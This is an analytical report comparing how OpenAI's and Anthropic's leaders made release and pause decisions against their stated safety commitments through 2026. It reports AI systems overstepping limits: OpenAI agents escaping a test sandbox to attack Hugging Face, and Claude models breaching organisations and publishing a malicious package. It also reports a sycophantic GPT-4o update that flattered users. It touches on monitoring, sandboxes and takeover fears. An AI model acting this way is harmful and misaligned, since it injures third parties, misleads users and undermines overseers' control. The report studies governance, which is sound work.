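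Over the weekend, executives told the board that unless Altman returned, OpenAI would be destroyed, which would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that Toner was the most supportive of it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

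On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They may have believed in him, but they also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion.

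Murati and Sutskever both signed. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Sutskever testified he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati had complained about Altman's honesty and supplied much of the evidence against him, but she feared the company was "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

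The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and Microsoft could in effect reverse its decision, so the board was not the whole decision unit.

### How far the dispute was about risk

Six months before Sutskever voted to fire Altman, the two agreed, at least in public, about the risk of extinction from AI. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement, which The New Atlantis quotes, that reducing that risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

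The directors explained Altman's removal mainly in terms of candour and control. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety.

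In March 2024 OpenAI summarised an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI's new directors commissioned the investigation and never published the full report. But Toner and McCauley, who had strong reasons to dispute its findings, describe the central problem in much the same way.

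Risk still mattered, because some of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher", Piedmont Exedra reports. A chief executive misleading the board about whether a model has passed a safety review is more serious than misleading it about marketing, because without accurate information about safety reviews the board can't tell whether the company is keeping its promises.

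Altman rejects the accusation. Under cross-examination he said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

The crisis was therefore mostly a dispute about candour and control, which the directors' beliefs about risk made more serious. The directors were not voting on a release, so the crisis is poor evidence that leaders who disagree about risk release models they shouldn't. It is better evidence that disagreement among leaders can stay hidden, because OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted its chief executive gone for at least a year before the vote without the public knowing.

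### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling superintelligence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, would lead the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The promise was less generous than it may sound. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise and 400 two years later, the team's 20 units are only 5% of the new total. OpenAI also never explained publicly how it would measure the 20%.

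In May 2024, people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Sutskever had resigned on 14 May. Leike left the same week and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

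OpenAI appears to have broken this promise. The four years hadn't run out, so in theory it could still have given the computing power to other safety researchers, but it had promised that power to this team, which no longer existed. The promise gets no verdict here because providing computing power for research isn't a release decision.

Altman and Brockman replied that OpenAI had helped raise awareness of AI's risks and had laid the foundations for deploying capable systems safely. They argued that OpenAI would need to test thoroughly and tie its next steps closely to what it learned. Sutskever gave a milder account of his departure than Leike gave of his. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

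Murati also left in September 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of that year. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than those they replaced.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, was much more specific than its charter. The company would score each model's risk in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and release only those that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions.

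GPT-4o, a faster model that could hold spoken conversations, was the first major test of these rules. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed the catastrophic-risk tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

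OpenAI rated GPT-4o as medium risk, which allowed the release. The framework required tests but didn't say how long they should take. The release therefore matches OpenAI's stated safety beliefs, but only just. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that a second analysis, done after the launch, found the model had exceeded the company's limit on persuasion. OpenAI stood by its original decision.

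This is one of the few cases where we can see something close to the decision. Safety staff wanted more time, but the leadership had set a date, and a rival's event was a day away. The staff finished the tests in the time they had, and OpenAI launched on schedule. Their objections do not seem to have changed the date, which is what we would expect if competition matters more.

Testing periods continued to shrink. According to Storyboard18, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers had only days to check some new models, citing eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI responded that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

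### An update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was so sycophantic that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In its own account, published in May, OpenAI said some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, and users in a trial liked it. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. Its leaders gave more weight to the test and trial results than to the testers' impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

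OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave had prohibited flattering users since at least February, so the release did not match the company's stated position. But the rule was not about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI didn't know how badly the model would break it. The case is more useful as an example of dissent that reached the decision-makers before the release but didn't stop it. The testers' objection was vague, and they had no measurement to support it.

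Users found the problem within days and OpenAI corrected it, which supporters of iterative deployment could fairly cite in its defense. But around 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and some of them were vulnerable enough that constant praise for their ideas could harm them.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was not numerical.

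### What a rival's release would permit

Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published a new version of its safety framework. In it, the company added that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, though OpenAI makes all these judgements itself.

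The reasoning is defensible because withholding a model that can help make a pathogen protects few people if a rival has already given everyone a similar one. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2019, when it noted that others could already train a model like the mid-sized GPT-2. But a second dangerous model can still add to the risk, for example if it is cheaper or easier to use. And if every company adopts such a clause, one careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry.

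In its 2018 charter, by contrast, OpenAI had committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. The two commitments are compatible, since the charter's applies to careful rivals and the other to careless ones. In practice, though, a company is much more likely to judge its rivals careless than careful.

OpenAI announced no adjustment under the clause in 2025, so the clause did not lead to a verdict of "match only after a rule change". It would make that verdict harder to reach in future, because OpenAI could now lower a safeguard and still comply with the framework as written. The new version also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk on which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its other rules.

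### Whether matches became rarer as dissenters left

Two decisions from later in 2025 are evidence against a steady decline. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The company had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as high-risk and added the safeguards that the framework required.

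The same month, Altman delayed gpt-oss, OpenAI's first language model with openly published weights since GPT-2, to allow more safety tests. He said the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, found that it stayed below the high-risk level, and released the model in August. The delay may also have had a commercial motive, because a Chinese company, Moonshot, released a strong open model the day Altman announced the delay. But the tests addressed the danger he had named, and the release followed the framework.

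| Decision | Known disagreement beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 withheld, February 2019 | None | Cannot be told |
| GPT-2 released in steps, May to November 2019 | None | Match |
| GPT-4 trial in India, 2022 | None | Mismatch |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Directors say nobody told them | Cannot be told |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Directors doubted what Altman told them about approvals | Cannot be told |
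| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Murati and Sutskever distrusted Altman | Cannot be told |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff wanted more time | Match, narrowly |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers had doubts | Mismatch |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | None | Match |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | None | Match |

Two of the three decisions with a clear verdict before Sutskever and Leike resigned were matches, as were two of the three afterwards. If agreement made a company keep its word, matches should have become more common as dissenters left. However, six decisions are far too few to detect anything but a very large difference, and OpenAI released many other models in these years.

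The earlier and later releases are also hard to compare. Before December 2023 OpenAI had few public rules that could forbid a release, so four of the first six verdicts are "cannot be told". Later decisions were easier to judge because there were more rules, and perhaps easier to get right because the leaders could write rules they expected to meet. A release in 2025 might count as a match after a few days of testing, whereas GPT-4 was tested for months. Over the same period OpenAI gained hundreds of millions of users and stronger competitors, so an effect of the departures would be hard to separate from an effect of competition.

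"None" in the table means only that no disagreement is publicly known. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Until then, some of the people best able to describe a disagreement had a strong financial reason not to describe it.

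## Anthropic from 2021 to 2026, when its leaders largely agreed about risk

Seven people who had left OpenAI together founded Anthropic in 2021. If agreement about risk helps leaders keep their safety promises, the effect should be easier to see at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

### How far the leaders agreed

Anthropic's founders have said similar things about risk for years, and all seven still worked there five years after they started it. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe is not unusual at the company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

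This is good evidence of what the leaders say in public, but weaker evidence of what they say to one another. The founders own valuable shares and have reasons to look united. They are also close. Daniela Amodei, the president, is Dario's sister, and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, works on the company's safety policy. Janis would have expected members of a group like this to keep some doubts to themselves. Until 2024, some departing employees also signed agreements not to criticise Anthropic. The company then said it would not enforce them.

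The leaders also appear to have agreed on a strategy, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In this strategy, Anthropic builds powerful AI carefully, and competitors copy its safety practices to attract recruits and customers. Amodei tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

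That concession allows for either releasing or withholding almost any model, so two founders who disagreed about launching the best model in the world could both claim to be following the strategy.

For most of this period, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Jared Kaplan, another founder, has been the Responsible Scaling Officer since late 2024. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board. The trust does not approve individual releases, and there is no public sign that it has ever stopped one. It was meant to protect the company's mission from investors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without its consent.

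### The first Claude and the third

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay from that month, that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic probably lost the chance to launch the first famous chatbot by holding Claude back. But it gave this explanation about a year after deciding to wait, and no earlier public statement required it to do so. A small research company with few chips and no sales staff might have waited anyway. The verdict on both the delay and the release is therefore "cannot be told".

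In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Some people thought this broke a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, said that talking to Amodei had left him with the impression that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build frontier models to study them but would sell only the second best.

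Nobody has produced a public statement by Anthropic promising this. *Core Views* comes closest by expressing a wish not to speed up progress, but it doesn't define what would count as a violation. Two people remember the same private assurance, which is stronger evidence than one person's memory, but both may have mistaken a description of current plans for a commitment. It's also unclear how far Claude 3 moved the frontier, since GPT-4 was a year old by then. The verdict is again "cannot be told".

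### Claude Opus 4 and an edit eight days earlier

By 2025, Anthropic's releases could be tested against a firmer standard, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or chemical weapon needed the third level of protection, ASL-3. This level includes deployment measures against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers about pathogens, and security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights.

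When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, people who used it to plan how to acquire a biological weapon did about two and a half times as well as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied them when it released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The safeguards included filters that were expensive to build and sometimes blocked harmless questions. A company that wanted to avoid these safeguards could have argued that the test was inconclusive.

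On 14 May, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research pointed out that this exempted theft by any employee who already had access to systems that process the weights, which could be a lot of people.

The old wording would have ruled out the release if Anthropic's security could not have stopped such an employee in May 2025, and Anthropic didn't say whether it could. A company that already met a standard would have had little reason to loosen it eight days before it applied. But the part of the rule about misuse by customers did not change, and Anthropic followed it. The release counts as a match, though possibly only because Anthropic changed the rule first.

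### The pledge to pause and what replaced it

The 2023 policy contained a promise that other companies' frameworks mostly lacked. Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to protect them. The later versions set this out in steps:

1. Test whether a new model has reached a capability threshold.
2. If it has, or if the tests cannot rule it out, apply the required safeguards before releasing it.
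3. If the safeguards aren't ready, bring the risk down in the meantime, for example by withdrawing the model or deleting its weights.
4. Until the security safeguards are in place, train nothing equally or more capable.

Hubinger defended such policies in his 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a company is more likely to agree to stop at a specific danger sign than to stop immediately.

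From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless, provided it openly acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a similar exception six months later.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge. Anthropic now listed separately what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards to the industry list. It promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and to grade its progress towards them. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

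Anthropic's old policy made a pause depend only on the gap between a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would delay development only if it judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant and also had a significant lead. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), an article by the news site Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked such a lead over a competitor.

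If every AI company adopted this condition, the company in front could wait until the second one caught up, but then neither would have a significant lead, so neither would have to wait. The leader could lose its advantage, but the rule could never slow the field below the pace of the company in second place.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' case

Karnofsky, who had promoted safety policies of this kind before he joined Anthropic, argued in a personal post for rewriting this one. He thought the old policy had done some good, because the approaching ASL-3 deadline made the company build protections that it might otherwise have put off. But he did not think a careful company should stop alone while less careful ones continued. He also worried that rigid rules put staff under pressure to find a model safe when finding it dangerous would halt the company.

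Anthropic gave three further reasons. Tests had become too ambiguous to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not adopted the regulation Anthropic had hoped for. And any company would probably need government help to reach the highest level of security, which would stop a determined attack by a major state. Kaplan told Time that no one would have been helped if Anthropic had stopped training while competitors were "blazing ahead".

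The complaint about tests is well founded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined Anthropic's February Risk Report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. The company's conclusion that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

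Critics can use the same fact against Anthropic. Under the old policy, a model needed the safeguards unless tests could rule the danger out, so if the company could not measure the danger, the policy called for more caution. Chris Painter of METR told Time that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that danger might grow gradually, without any single moment that set off an alarm.

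The critics' strongest point is that when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, it knew, as everyone did, that OpenAI and Google would keep going. The fact that competitors had not stopped was therefore hardly a reason to abandon the promise. A pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing hurts the company. Employees joined Anthropic, and outsiders argued for trusting it, partly because of that pledge.

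The change could have been both an honest update and a response to pressure. Karnofsky's argument is coherent, Anthropic published its reasons, and the 2024 exception for rivals shows that its leaders had doubts about stopping alone well before they rewrote the policy, so the reasoning doesn't look like an excuse they invented that winter. But they gave competition as the reason, so by their own account they made the change under pressure. They also made it when the old thresholds were getting harder to rule out, which is when the pledge might have started to constrain them.

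Anthropic did resist some pressure. In the same week, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to punish the company unless it let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

Version 3.0 has no verdict of its own because a new policy isn't a release decision. No release since then is known to have broken the old wording, but violations are much harder to detect because Anthropic no longer has to say whether it would have met the old requirements. The change does show how the leaders' agreement worked. Changing the policy needed the board's approval, in consultation with the trust, and no founder or director publicly defended the pledge.

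### Holding back Mythos

Six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it to a group of technology companies and other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical Tech Trenches article, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

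Anthropic's later releases fit the motive it gave, because the versions it sold to the public limited hacking more than most other uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only approved customers could use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards were designed to allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A shortage of chips could explain a small launch in April, since the model was expensive to run, but not why the company later put different limits on the same model.

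Yet no earlier promise required any of this, and Anthropic said its decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The verdict has to be "cannot be told", even though this is among the clearest cases of an AI company giving up sales because of a danger its leaders had described. Anthropic also thought it was several months ahead at the time, which is when the competition view predicts restraint.

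### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations. It had been testing their hacking skills in environments that should have been closed, but some tests were misconfigured. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a report by Anadolu Agency, said the incidents went back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

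In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. These were pauses in testing and training, and this report gives no verdict on them. Anthropic continued to sell its models in the meantime and released Fable 5.1 in September.

### A resignation, an essay and a launch

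On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He said he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his reasons as insincere.

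Hubinger publicly supported Coxon's view of the danger. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and Coxon left, although they held much the same belief about the risk.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, had resigned in February, before Coxon did, with a letter about how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions. Neither man could block a release, so their departures don't show a split in the leadership. The departures may have made the remaining staff slightly more united.

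Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

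He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
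- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei added that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm that they are, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) called it the company's first release since the call for pacing and gave several reasons to think the release was consistent with that call. Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. It scored better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, and it was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits that users set. It also had the safeguards that Anthropic used for its most capable models.

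Anthropic is right about the essay's wording. Amodei had asked for time and outside checks, and had never proposed an end to launches. But Anthropic was already using outside testers before September, so the release looks much as it would have without the essay. In the announcement, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, which suggests a modest advance for the field, but also calls Opus 5.5 "the new leading model".

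The essay included no standard for how much time is adequate. Either ten days or ten months of further testing would satisfy it, so the verdict is "cannot be told".

### METR gets a desk

Anthropic acted on its one firm commitment within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could object to publicly. Other evaluators had less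 favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needed permission to publish.

Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) became the first test of the arrangement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see what METR concluded and what kinds of evidence are missing, but they often can't check the reasoning.

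In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the commitment excellent but thought the access fell short of the full promise. That seems fair, since the essay had promised access like that of employees, who can see a model's architecture. Still, an outside body could now publicly contradict Anthropic about its safety practices. Experts quoted by NDTV had a more basic concern, that the companies choose who reviews them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see and no settled way to pay for them.

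### New models, a stock market listing and a delayed training run

According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and began marketing its shares to investors the next day. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as better than Opus 5.5 on almost every capability Anthropic tested, and 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1. Anthropic again limited the Mythos version to organisations it had verified. Like the September launch, this one neither broke nor followed a specific promise, so the verdict is "cannot be told".

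Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay on pacing. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees would move from developing more capable models to work such as alignment.

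Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) lists paused model launches among the company's other voluntary steps. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

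Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November date, and a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage of work. But a filing of 26 October had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risks, even Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

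It is unclear how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even a year with six weeks of no progress would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks did before. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a loss, though index funds also had to buy the stock that afternoon.

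Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the steps but thought they were far too small. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than America's lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. They want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not name a test result that would change his mind.

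He did ask for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Anthropic had dropped a similar rule for itself in February. The two positions are consistent if he thinks restraint works only when it binds everyone, but until such a law passes, Anthropic decides for itself when to wait.

### A dispute about what the leaders believe

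In late November, Axios reported a different consensus among some employees associated with Amodei, who believed that humans would and should safely hand over authority to AI instead of fighting to keep it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed this, and Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

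The report relied on unnamed sources, and rivals had an interest in spreading it. But if it is even partly right, Anthropic's leaders may agree on something they have not fully stated in public, which a test based on their public statements would miss. The tension between two of the company's own statements is more concrete. Amodei wrote that it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models by itself, while the company told investors in its filing that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next".

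### What the decisions had to be consistent with

| Decision | Earlier statement that applied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude withheld, 2022 | None published | Cannot be told |
| Claude released, March 2023 | None that ruled it out | Cannot be told |
| Claude 3, March 2024 | A disputed private assurance | Cannot be told |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Match, possibly only after a rule change |
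| Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | None that required it | Cannot be told |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Call for adequate time and outside checks | Cannot be told |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The same call | Cannot be told |

Only one of these seven decisions had to meet a specific public rule, so they can't show that Anthropic keeps its word more often than OpenAI. They also leave out many other models that Anthropic released under its policy without much dispute.

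No rule required the two decisions that best fit the leaders' fears, in 2022 and April 2026, and supporters of consensus could cite them as evidence that leaders who share a fear don't need a rule. But Anthropic also released the first Claude after losing its lead to ChatGPT, and it gave up its promise to pause because competitors had not stopped. In these last two cases, its leaders seem to have agreed as much about the competition as about the risk.

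## OpenAI in 2026 and whether incidents or agreement brought restraint

Less than three years after its board dismissed and reinstated Altman, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and held back one it had planned to release. By September 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, were both calling for a slower pace. If their agreement led to this restraint, they should have agreed before OpenAI stopped training or held back the model.

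| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
| Later in July | Staff at several companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that its new model, Astra, has Critical hacking abilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra |
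| 6 September | Pachocki argues against racing ahead |
| 12 September | Altman agrees that companies need to pace the frontier |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet, and a second pause begins |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 22 November | Pachocki proposes common limits for the industry |

Both pauses followed an incident, and the first came before the two leaders' statements in September. This timing favours incidents over agreement as the explanation, but it isn't enough to establish what caused the pauses.

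### The July attack and the first pause

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them got out of the test environment and worked together to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Over the following weeks, it isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was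 still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the top level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The new restrictions fit the first reason, the attack, well because they covered what had gone wrong in July, which was internet access, code execution and unmonitored use of tools. OpenAI would not have needed these restrictions if it had only been waiting for chips. It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

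OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had described this danger 15 months earlier, warning that a model able to get around sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Yet before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models used tools. The leaders already had a document stating this belief, and the attack changed how they acted on it.

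### What the framework required of Astra

The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The rule for hacking required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.

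OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter controls but let some of the rest continue. This was less than a full halt, though OpenAI had not yet formally rated the model Critical.

OpenAI did so on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

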